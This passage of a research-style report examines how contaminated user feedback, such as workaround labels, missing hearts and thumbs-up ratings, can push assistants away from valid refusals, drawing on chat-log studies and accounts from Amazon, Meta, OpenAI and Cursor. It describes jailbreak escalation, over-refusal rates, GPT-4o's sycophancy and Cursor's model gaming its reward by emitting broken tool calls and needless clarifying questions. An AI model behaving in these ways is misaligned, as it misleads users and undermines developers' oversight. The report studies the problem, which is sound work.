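| Half careful judges, half users who always prefer compliance | 40% | −0.41 |

Careful judges prefer the refusal 80 percent of the time, so the gap in scores is ln(0.8/0.2), or ln 4. Randomly flipping a fifth of the labels leaves 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent favoring the refusal. This cuts the gap roughly in half, but the refusal still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below 50 percent.

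Users who always prefer compliance make mistakes in only one direction, so their mistakes don't cancel out. If they supply half the labels, and the careful users who supply the other half favour the refusal 80 percent of the time, only 40 percent of all labels favour the refusal. This reverses the ranking of the two responses, so training would push the assistant towards complying.

The tipping point is easy to find. If a share s of the labels comes from users who always prefer compliance, the refusal keeps (1 − s) × 0.8 of the total, and the two responses tie when this equals one half:

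s = 1 − 0.5 / 0.8 = 37.5 percent

The share of workaround labels needed to overturn a preference for refusal depends on how strongly the careful judges agree. If they were unanimous, it would take 50 percent of the labels. If only 60 percent of them preferred the refusal, about 17 percent would be enough, so preferences for borderline refusals are the easiest to overturn.

Pasch's votes suggest that real data could be well past this point. Excluding ties, refusals of flagged prompts won only about a fifth of their comparisons. If careful judges would have preferred 80 percent of those refusals, three-quarters of the votes would have to come from people who always favour compliance to produce that result. But nobody asked careful judges about those prompts, some of the refusals may have been mistaken, and the models are now several generations old.

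The same arithmetic shows why shuffling the answers matters. Suppose 72 percent of users always choose the first answer and the rest are careful. If the refusal comes first half the time, it wins 58 percent of the labels and the gap shrinks to 0.34, but the refusal still ranks higher. If the refusal always comes second, it wins only 22 percent and the gap is −1.24. Users behave identically in both cases, but their carelessness causes random error when the answers are shuffled and systematic error when the order is fixed.

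### What more data can and cannot fix

With few labels, chance alone can put the wrong response ahead, and random flips make this more likely. Collecting more labels corrects the order. For two closely matched responses, a 20 percent flip rate means a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels to be as sure of the order as without flips. More labels do not restore the size of the gap, which would still settle at 0.75 in the example. Kireyev applies the same statistical principle to his refusal labels, arguing that errors unrelated to the outcome shrink the measured effect but cannot reverse it.

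Random error can still distort a ranking when the true gaps are tiny. Zhao and colleagues replaced 10 percent of the votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset with random ones. Of the three models whose rankings they checked, one rose five places, one fell five and one stayed where it was. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003 percent of votes could change the order at the top. The gap between a refusal and a compliant answer is usually much larger than the gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard, which can be almost tied.

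When error is systematic, extra labels make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. If the mixture of users produces a true share of 40 percent, a sample of 100 labels will usually show between 30 and 50 percent, which a cautious developer might call inconclusive. A sample of 10,000 will usually show between 39 and 41 percent, which looks like firm evidence that people prefer compliance.

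A reward model can also spread systematic error to prompts that nobody labelled. It learns which features of a response predict which response is preferred, and the wording of a refusal is easy to detect. If refusals consistently lose on one set of prompts, the model may score similar wording lower elsewhere, even where careful judges would all want a refusal. Random flips contain no such pattern, although a large model might memorise some of them. This is an inference from how reward models work, and the example above doesn't cover it because it has only one pair of responses.

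### Who gives the feedback

The 37.5 percent threshold is a share of labels, not of users, so it matters who gives ratings. Suppose 20 percent of users are frustrated and always prefer compliance. If everyone is equally likely to give feedback, the valid refusal gets 64 percent of the labels. If frustrated users are three times as likely as others to rate a refusal, they supply 43 percent of the labels and the refusal's share drops to 46 percent, so the compliant response wins even though 80 percent of users are careful judges. The two responses tie when frustrated users are 2.4 times as likely as others to rate.

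The people who give feedback on AI assistants are clearly a small and unusual group, though nobody appears to have measured whether frustrated users rate more often. Copilot Arena collected 11,604 votes from 4.5 million suggestions, or about one vote for every 390. Users were less likely to vote when suggestions arrived more slowly, and a programmer who rejected both suggestions left no vote. Termignon and colleagues list self-selection among the influences on their own rankings.

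Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Hearts clustered in areas such as personal writing, recommendations and emotional bonding with the AI. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, treating every message without one as a negative example. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, and the reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals. If a developer counts a missing heart as disapproval, systematic error can therefore arise even when no frustrated user has pressed a button.

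Refusals also change which users stay in the conversation to give feedback. Kireyev compared nearly identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and conversation log with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect, and they included the GPT-3.5 conversations with all the empty messages. Of the non-empty messages sent after a refusal in those conversations, 78 percent repeated or escalated the refused request.

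Selection could therefore bias the ratings in either direction. People who leave after a refusal often don't rate it, which makes refusals look more acceptable in explicit ratings than they were. Those who keep trying have more chances to rate, and one persistent user can produce many labels. Which effect is larger probably differs between products, and Kireyev warns that both of his data sources attract enthusiasts and testers.

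Some of the selection may happen before anyone types a request. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, note that refusals can affect which models people use and whether they make risky requests at all. The users who most dislike refusals could then leave a strict assistant for a permissive one, and the companies that run the two assistants would collect different labels for the same response.

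## What logs of real conversations show

Researchers can observe some of these users in two large public collections of chatbot conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS) comes from the site behind Chatbot Arena, where people go mainly to test and compare models. WildChat comes from a free chatbot that gave users access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations. Liu and colleagues, who studied both, describe LMSYS conversations as shorter, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, and WildChat conversations as longer, with more complex instructions. Someone testing a model may provoke a refusal just to see how it responds, so WildChat is probably the better guide to how people behave when they have work to finish.

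### Five categories of feedback

Liu and colleagues took their five categories, one for praise and four for negative feedback, from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024). One of the three researchers read the first 300 multi-turn LMSYS conversations, excluded any that were offensive, unsettling or not in English, and found 101 cases of feedback in the remaining 223.

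| Category | Cases | A workaround that could fall here |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 37 | Asking again as a crime novelist |
| Asking for something the answer left out | 24 | Typing "continue" after a length cap |
| Correction (with a fix) | 18 | Insisting that the assistant can do what it declined to do |
| Complaint (without a fix) | 13 | Objecting to a refusal until the model gives in |
| Praise | 9 | Encouraging the model to go on with a forbidden task |

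The last column is an inference, not part of the original scheme. Workarounds could appear in any category, because the categories describe how a user worded a message, not why they sent it.

Rephrasing is the closest of the five to a workaround. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe the user as ignoring the last response and asking again as if the conversation had just begun, as the nurse does when she returns as a novelist. But people also reword a request because their first attempt was unclear. Liu and colleagues gave their automatic labeller the example "By house, I mean apartments, not condo", in which the user clarifies a request that the assistant had not obstructed. A count of rephrasings therefore mixes workarounds with ordinary clarification. It also misses some rewording, because Liu and colleagues rank rephrasing last in priority, so a message that points out an error and rewords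 the request is labelled a correction.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest turning a rephrasing into a preference pair, on the assumption that the second response is better than the first. This is reasonable when the user was clarifying a request. But if the user was disguising a request that the model had refused, the pair would label the refusal as worse than the answer. If the refusal was valid, training on this pair would push the model toward the opposite of the developer's policy.

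### Feedback grows as conversations go on

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth on. In LMSYS, the share rose from 43 of 74 second messages to 24 of 25 messages from the fifth on. Most of the feedback was negative.

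These shares are probably too high to apply to chatbots in general. The LMSYS conversations were ones in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The counts by turn also add up to fewer messages than the paper's totals, and its summary gives the share only as more than half of later messages. A share close to 100 percent suggests that the categories include ordinary next steps, such as asking for the pasta recipe to be vegan. The shares grow because people who get a good first answer tend to leave, so long conversations come mostly from people who still need something.

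The LMSYS part of this sample also excludes offensive conversations, and with them many of the conversations in which users were most likely to be pushing against a refusal. Liu and colleagues' larger automatic analysis is more informative about those.

### Praise for not refusing

For that analysis, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini find messages containing praise or negative feedback in the full collections. They then used Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, to compare 1,000 user prompts whose answers drew praise, 1,000 whose answers drew negative feedback, and 1,000 random prompts from each collection. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read through examples and found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request.

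They also scored the prompts for quality, using criteria such as how specific and complex they were. The LMSYS prompts that led to praise had the lowest average of the three groups (0.18, against 0.31 for random prompts). Many were attempts at jailbreaking, or getting a model to break its own rules, and users were praising the model to encourage it to continue. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise scored slightly higher than the other groups (0.33 against 0.31). Users there may have been thanking the model for handling a demanding request well, so praise can mean different things on different sites.

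This is the most direct evidence that workarounds reach preference labels, but its strength is unclear. The difference in toxicity was small, and Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the examples they read were jailbreaks. Also, in the fully labelled conversations, only about a quarter of the messages GPT-4o-mini marked as praise were actually praise. If its mistakes were roughly random, they would have diluted the praise group with ordinary prompts, and the real difference could be larger than the measured one.

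### How often models refuse

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found few refusals. They grouped model responses by meaning, and the group that looked like refusals held about 2.5 percent of responses in LMSYS and less than 1 percent in WildChat. The share did not differ meaningfully between responses that drew praise, responses that drew negative feedback and random ones. They concluded that users give feedback mostly because an answer was poor, not because the model refused.

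The conclusion is plausible for feedback as a whole, but the comparison could easily have missed a difference. If each group held 1,000 responses, as in the toxicity analysis, a gap of about 1.4 percentage points could be due to chance. So refusals could have been 50% more common among the responses that drew negative feedback, and the comparison might not have detected it. If nearly every follow-up counts as negative feedback, the negative group is also close to a random sample.

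Other counts are higher, partly because researchers count different things. Kireyev had an AI judge decide whether each response declined the request on grounds of safety, policy or capability. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) searched 450 WildChat conversations about programming for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I don't have access to". *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) categorised 10,536 messages from ChatGPT histories donated by 36 undergraduates, and included a category for answers in which ChatGPT stated a limitation.

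| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, LMSYS | Responses grouped as refusals | About 2.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, WildChat | Responses grouped as refusals | Under 1% |
| Kireyev, LMSYS | Responses judged to be refusals | 6% for Vicuna-33b, 22% for Llama-2-13b-chat |
| Kireyev, WildChat general traffic | Responses judged to be refusals | 2% to 6%, depending on the model |
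| Ammari and colleagues | Turns in which ChatGPT stated a limitation | About 7% |
| *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* | Conversations with at least one "I cannot" or similar | 31% |

The 31 percent is a share of conversations, not responses, and the sample over-represents conversations in which the model did not simply write the program. The models also differ, since Kireyev's general WildChat traffic dates from 2024 and 2025 and Liu and colleagues' from 2023. Even so, the definition of refusal matters a great deal. For GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, a second classifier reclassified 82 percent of the supposed refusals as compliance, perhaps because the model often declined part of a request and helped with the rest.

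### Rare overall but concentrated

Contaminated labels can do harm even when refusals are rare overall. Suppose a developer has 100,000 labels and 2.5 percent of them, or 2,500, concern refusals. If 1,000 of those come from users who always prefer compliance, only 1 percent of the dataset is contaminated, and someone checking 200 labels at random would expect to find two bad ones. But those 1,000 labels make up 40 percent of the refusal labels, which is above the 37.5 percent at which the valid refusal lost its lead in the earlier worked example.

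These numbers are invented, and no study has measured the real share. But evidence suggests that refusals cluster. In Kireyev's data, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 42 percent of the prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool scored as riskiest. Some people also send many risky prompts. Kireyev's largest set of risky conversations with GPT-4.1-mini contains 20,690 conversations from only 1,017 internet addresses, or about 20 each, so a few people could supply many of the labels about refusals.

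Counting refusals also misses the praise that Liu and colleagues described. When a user thanks a model for answering an improper request, the answer receives positive feedback, and the conversation may contain no refusal. Praise is scarce (9 of the 101 cases that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found by hand), so a fairly small number of jailbreakers could account for a noticeable part of it. A developer who fine-tuned a model on praised answers would then be including some that its own policy forbids.

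So contamination may be rare across a whole dataset but common in the part used to teach a model when to refuse. This is an inference from separate findings, and the logs are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

### What users do after a refusal

Users who stay after a refusal mostly try again. Kireyev used an AI judge to sort 3,046 messages that people sent after a model refused a risky prompt. Of the non-empty messages, 58 percent repeated or reworded the request. Another 20 percent escalated, for example by telling the model to play a character without rules, compared with 6.5 percent of messages after an ordinary answer. Complaints were eight times as common after a refusal as after an ordinary answer. A developer who treated a longer conversation as a sign of satisfaction would misread most of these users.

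Some people try again in a new conversation. One WildChat user pasted the same jailbreak prompt into two conversations in the same month. The model refused in one, and the user left, but it complied in the other, and the user carried on. On its own, the conversation with the refusal looks like someone giving up, and the other looks like someone succeeding at the first attempt. Kireyev could connect them because WildChat includes each user's hashed IP address. LMSYS has no user identifiers, so nobody can link a user's conversations there.

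The students in Ammari and colleagues' study ran into more ordinary limits. One asked ChatGPT to answer an interview question about why they were qualified for a job in a student residence. ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications or experiences. The student then asked how to answer the question and got an outline, followed by a sample response when they asked for one. A preference pair made from this exchange would rank the outline above the first reply, which seems right, since ChatGPT could have helped from the start. But the sequence of refusal, rewording and success looks just like a jailbreak, and the only way to tell them apart is to check whether the first refusal was justified.

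Another student asked ChatGPT to compare two pages of a colouring book. ChatGPT said it could not see images, and the student replied "dumbass" and left. Across the group, students tended to send fewer messages the week after ChatGPT stated a limitation, but they were also less likely to stop using it altogether. Ammari and colleagues suggest that some students reworded their requests and stayed while others left. Both results are tentative because the group had only 36 students.

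How people feel about a refusal also depends on how many they have already had. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it when refusals were infrequent but not when they were frequent. A rating of one refusal may therefore partly reflect the user's history with the product, which is missing from a preference dataset that stores only the prompt, response and rating.

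### Newer signals of dissatisfaction and attention

Users rarely press a rating button, so researchers have looked for other signs of how they felt, such as the length of the conversation. In the pilot for *MonitrLLM* (2026), a system for collecting people's own evaluations of their chats, 61.5 percent of conversations included a follow-up. Participants reported a failure in 30 percent of those and in 12 percent of conversations without one. A follow-up is therefore some evidence of failure, but participants reported no failure in most conversations that had one. One participant sent 16 follow-ups and still rated the conversation 4 out of 5.

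The wording of the next message helps somewhat. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) compared users' messages with their own reports of dissatisfaction and found that it was detectable "to some extent". Changes in how a user wrote and behaved were a useful clue. Users' own reports are a better test than a third person's guesses, but users who are dissatisfied with an answer may well write the same things as users who are dissatisfied with a limit.

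Other methods assign a fixed meaning to what users do. *TRACE* (2026) lists signs of dissatisfaction for a system that diagnoses failures in AI agents. It groups abruptly ending a session with giving a thumbs-down as high-confidence signs, and treats a sudden change of topic as a weaker sign that the user gave up. But people also leave or change topic when they have what they needed.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that turns such signals into preference labels. It uses WildFeedback, a dataset of about 89,000 WildChat conversations that GPT-4 checked for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction. GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in about 12 percent of them and satisfaction in 5 percent. DRIFT uses the more common signal, dissatisfaction. The response that the user complained about always becomes the rejected response in a preference pair, and the model being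 trained writes the preferred one after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve.

This makes sense when the original answer was poor. If it was a valid refusal, the pair would mark the refusal as the mistake, though it would do less harm if the model refused again in its new response. DRIFT also starts by training on 491 conversations in which a user was dissatisfied, the model revised its response and the user was then satisfied. A successful jailbreak could follow the same pattern. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the complaints concerned refusals, so the size of the problem in this dataset is unknown.

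Tracking users' mouse movements and gaze may eventually help with careless ratings. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* reports on 59 paid crowd workers who asked chatbots about topics of their choice while software tracked their mouse and, through a webcam, their gaze. A model given only the text correctly predicted which of two responses a worker would prefer about 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64 percent.

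Some workers barely read the responses, though they had to rate each one before they could ask another question. A developer with this kind of data could give less weight to ratings from people who had not read the response. But reading habits differed widely between people, and where workers looked also depended on the response's length and position on the screen, so a short glance can mean a careless rating, a fast reader or a short response. Mouse movements closely followed eye movements only for longer responses, which workers had to scroll.

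### What a log leaves out

Logs record what people typed, but not why. Ammari and colleagues say that they could not examine students' intentions beyond what the messages showed. In one of their examples, ChatGPT wrongly told a student that a name in their code was invalid, the student replied "its fine its right", and ChatGPT thanked them for the praise. An automatic labeller could misread the reply in the same way. Identifying a workaround often depends on knowing the user's intent, since a nurse posing as a novelist and an actual novelist can send identical messages.

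Logs also show little about tasks that people abandon. If a conversation ends after a refusal, the user may have accepted it, given up, found the answer elsewhere or decided that the question wasn't important. If someone expects a refusal and never asks, the logs contain no record of the task.

People can also change their minds about a refusal later. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, drew on interviews with six users and ten mental health professionals. One user was angry when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject and told him to seek help, but later said it "did the right thing". If he had pressed thumbs-down at the time, the label would have recorded his anger, and nothing in the log would have shown that he changed his mind. Only six users volunteered for interviews, so the study can't show how common this is.

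Another of the six moved to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused her, and found it could give her at least some guidance. In OpenAI's records her conversation would stop, and in Google's it would look like a new request from a fairly satisfied user. Neither company could tell from its own logs that she had used the second conversation to work around the refusal in the first.

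## What companies report from training on live user feedback

Unlike researchers with public logs, companies can train a model on what users do, release it and see how users respond. Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have all published accounts of doing this, and the results were mostly good. None of them measured how many of their labels came from workarounds, although Amazon trained on behaviour that is sometimes close to a workaround.

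### Rephrasings that improved Alexa

When Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, hears "play maj and dragons", it replies that it can't find the artist. Some users give up, some ask for pop music instead, and some repeat the request more clearly as "play imagine dragons". *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learns from the successful second attempts. The next time Alexa hears "play maj and dragons", the system silently replaces it with "play imagine dragons".

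Many of these rephrasings only correct a mishearing, but others are closer to workarounds. Alexa did not understand "don't ever play that song again", so users said "thumbs down this song". When Alexa could not find a satellite radio station by name, users asked for its channel number.

The team took three months of anonymised requests from millions of customers and divided them into sessions, with gaps of no more than 45 seconds between requests. A session failed if the user told Alexa to stop, or left after Alexa could not do what they asked. Every other session counted as a success. For each request, the system then compared the probability that it would succeed as worded with the probability that a session starting with it would end in success at some other wording. If the other wording had the better chance, the system adopted it as a rewrite. In an illustration with three users who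 wanted the album *Despicable Me*, the original wording never succeeded, but sessions that began with it had a two-in-three chance of ending in success at "play despicable me".

Annotators checked 5,679 of the rewrites and judged 93.4 percent accurate. In a live test lasting more than two weeks, rewriting reduced the rate of failed requests by over 30 percent. Three months after the release, rewrites that had made things significantly better outnumbered those that had made them worse by 11.8 to 1.

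This is good evidence that users' workarounds can be useful training data. The system linked each success to the original request, which helped, but an ordinary chat log would not make that link for the nurse who posed as a novelist. The system also required the same pattern from many customers and dropped any rewrite that did significantly worse than the original request.

The bad rewrites came from users who had settled for something else. The system learned to turn a request for Lil Wayne's "Carter five" into "Carter four", and a request for one user's "swaggy playlist" into "shuffle my songs". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that requests like the one for "Carter five" had failed for a time, so people asked for something similar. Someone who settles for another album doesn't usually complain, and the system counted a session without a complaint as a success.

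Alexa's failures were also mistakes that Amazon wanted to fix, whereas some of a chat assistant's refusals are valid. Users who are refused can often get an answer by posing as novelists, so the same method applied to a chat assistant would lead it to treat the plain request like the disguised one. That would help the nurse if the policy allows her question, but it would amount to an automatic jailbreak if the request is forbidden.

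Once the rewrites were live, they distorted the logs that the system learned from. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alexa hearing "play theme" when people wanted the song "Team". The system learned to substitute "play team by lorde", after which "play theme" appeared to work. The logs then showed no failure to correct, so the next round of training dropped the rewrite, the failures returned, and the cycle could begin again. Logging the rewrite as if the user had said it caused the opposite error, because a bad rewrite then made a good request look faulty.

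The solution was to record users' words separately from the system's and to weight each rewrite by whether it did better than the original. In nearly six weeks of live tests, this reduced failures by 23 to 31 percent compared with the earlier method, depending on the language. A company that trains a chat assistant on its own logs could face the same problem whenever it removes a limit users had worked around, because the same message can mean different things before and after the change.

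### Hearts and refusals at Meta

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is the clearest published case of live feedback working against valid refusals. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. New users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point larger share of the chatbot's messages on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5 percent higher.

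Because hearts were rare, the team built a dataset of a million examples in which 10 percent had hearts. The reward model trained on it was good at predicting hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version received from real users. But the model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

Han and colleagues used a lightweight safety classifier to remove examples that worked against safety, but this only marginally reduced the reward model's bias against valid refusals. They decided against major filtering, partly to avoid introducing new biases, and kept the adversarial examples. Instead, they relied on a separate safety reward from a model trained on expert annotators' judgements.

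They do not explain why the filter did so little. It may have removed unsafe answers that had received hearts but left most of the valid refusals that had received none. If so, the bias came mainly from users who didn't click, and a filter that looks for bad clicks would not remove it.

The label format was probably not the main problem. In a side experiment, the team took a public set of annotators' preference pairs, kept one response from each pair and marked it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3 percent less accurate at ranking responses than one trained on the pairs. Good-or-bad labels can therefore work well when somebody has judged every response, but usually nobody has judged a response that lacks a heart.

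The team then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on the heart reward, with helpfulness fixed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Over-refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
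| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts broke the safety rules more often than the baseline and over-refused slightly less, as expected if hearts made the model more likely to comply. However, tripling the weight on hearts did not increase violations further, and over-refusals rose most of the way back to the baseline. Han and colleagues do not give the number of test prompts. With 1,000 prompts per version, chance could produce a gap of nearly three percentage points, twice the gap they found. The loss of helpfulness is more convincing because it grew with the weight.

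Both versions received more hearts than the baseline, but hearts were rare for all three. The baseline received 1,000 hearts per million prompts, the moderate version about 1,097, and the aggressive version about 1,280. The moderate version's true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 percent.

All three versions had the safety reward, so the experiment cannot show what the hearts would have done without it. The team also did not count workarounds or train a chatbot on the filtered data for comparison. Some hearts may have come from people thanking the chatbot for a forbidden answer, as users did in the public logs, but the lack of hearts on refusals could have caused the bias on its own.

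Users often gave a heart as they were leaving, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The clearest damage from training on hearts was that the chatbots said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation, the aggressive version answered a string of gibberish by repeatedly saying goodbye.

This is a measured case of systematic error in live feedback. The users weren't working around a limit and were probably sincere, but they tended to react at the end of a conversation, so farewells got credit for the whole conversation. Similarly, the user with the canal report put her thumbs-up under the last of four pieces.

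### Why Meta used later signals more cautiously

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a newer report from Meta, describes similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. It covers 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained separate models to predict what users would do after a response, such as give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, but concluded that these models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

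One reason was the timing of ratings. Users often gave no rating to an early clarifying question and saved their thumbs-up for the final answer, so the model that predicted thumbs-up favoured wordy answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and thanks are common. The models' predictions also reflected the user's mood earlier in the conversation instead of the latest response.

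Rating habits also depended on the activity. The ratio of positive to negative labels differed so much between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation that a model could score well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the response. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a similar problem with copying as a feedback signal. People often copy a good answer to a factual question, but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, even when they enjoyed it.

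Nie and colleagues do not discuss workarounds, but a workaround can also continue the conversation. Kireyev found that users commonly retry after a refusal, and a model that predicts whether the user will continue could count those retries as a sign that the refusal went well. That would be the opposite of the error Meta saw with hearts.

The team kept the thumbs-up and continuation models, but only as extra scores for ranking candidate responses for fine-tuning. Trained annotators supplied the main reward. They also marked whether each response was a false refusal, Meta's term for an over-refusal, so the team did not have to infer this from users' reactions. Across the 15 versions, the over-refusal rate in tests on user traffic fell from more than 20 percent to less than 5 percent. On internal traffic, it peaked above 30 percent and ended at around 20 percent. Much else changed between versions,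 so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the annotators' false-refusal labels.

Another experiment in the report supports the distinction between random and systematic error. Three annotators judged each pair of responses. The team trained reward models on different selections of their labels, then tested the models' accuracy on pairs where all three annotators had agreed. A model trained only on unanimous labels scored 70.9 percent, and one trained on a single randomly chosen label per pair scored 71.0 percent. Disagreement between annotators therefore did almost no harm. But the annotators were trained and followed the same guidelines, and their disagreements were probably less skewed in one direction than the reactions of users who had all met the same refusal.

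Even when the labels come from annotators, a model can get worse if the developer optimises too hard for them. The twelfth version of Meta's model won 70.7 percent of comparisons with its predecessor according to the reward model for user traffic, but only 43.7 percent according to the one for internal traffic. When Meta released it, use per active user fell by 2.9 percent. The team now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning. A decline after training on feedback therefore doesn't prove that the labels were contaminated.

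### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's best-known problem with user feedback came from an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which the company finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

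OpenAI's explanation doesn't establish that the ratings caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of the same update with and without the new reward. It also did not report how often agreeable answers received a thumbs-up, or why users gave one.

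The account didn't mention workarounds either. Some of the thumbs-ups may have come from users relieved to get past a refusal, but the account gives no reason to think that these mattered. A user who enjoys flattery and clicks thumbs-up is giving a sincere opinion of the response, so the label isn't contaminated. The case is better evidence that even sincere ratings can pull a model away from what its developer wants.

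The pre-release checks were vulnerable to the same bias. OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. Because user ratings had also helped train the model, good ratings in the test were weak evidence that it was good.

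OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that its models started putting goblins and gremlins in their metaphors because of a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward tended to favour responses with goblins or gremlins over responses to the same tasks without them.

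The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions increased at nearly the same relative rate in responses without that personality, and the company later found many examples containing goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. User ratings did not cause this, so it is not direct evidence about workarounds. But it shows that a slanted reward in a small part of training can affect a model's behaviour elsewhere, which makes it more plausible that a few thousand slanted labels about refusals could matter.

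OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained the creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Even filtering for specific words needed care, because most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. If a model became slightly too willing to comply, the cause would be harder to trace because there would be no single word to search for.

Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports from leaked documents that OpenAI is also hiring hundreds of contractors to turn users' conversations into labels. A contractor reads a real prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques several generated responses. One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

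This method uses the contractor's judgement instead of the user's, so a careless click in the original conversation does no harm. A contractor could still miss a disguised request, for example by reading only the nurse's second attempt and believing she was a novelist.

### What Cursor's model learned from discarded data

Cursor makes a code editor with its own AI model, Composer, and trains the model on users' reactions much faster than the other companies described here. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

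In a live comparison, this training made Composer's edits 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the user's code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent. Whether an edit stays is arguably a better signal than a thumbs-up, because programmers have a reason to remove code that does not work. But a programmer may keep a poor edit and repair it by hand, and the results do not distinguish these edits from ones that worked as written.

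Cursor's filtering also caused a problem in training. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and it sometimes produces invalid tool calls. Cursor originally discarded these examples from training, so they brought no negative reward, while failed attempts did. Composer therefore learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Broken calls can become more common without being rewarded. Reinforcement learning makes penalised actions less probable, and because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, unpenalised actions become more probable. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples.

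Composer also began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the code it changed, and it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask such questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited how often it asked. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the problem through its monitoring and changed the reward.

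Feedback had the opposite effect at Meta. Its thumbs-up model favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions, and its chatbots trained on hearts asked fewer follow-up questions. Meta and Cursor users may well have different tastes, but the difference also reflects what each company counted. Questions got few positive reactions at Meta because people waited until later to react, and they avoided penalties at Cursor because they contained no code.

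Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of gaming easier to catch, because people trying to get work done notice when the model does not help, and each failure then becomes a bug report. They add that the reward must capture what users want. Even then, what users want can differ from the developer's policy, and someone who has just talked a model out of a valid refusal is unlikely to report a bug.

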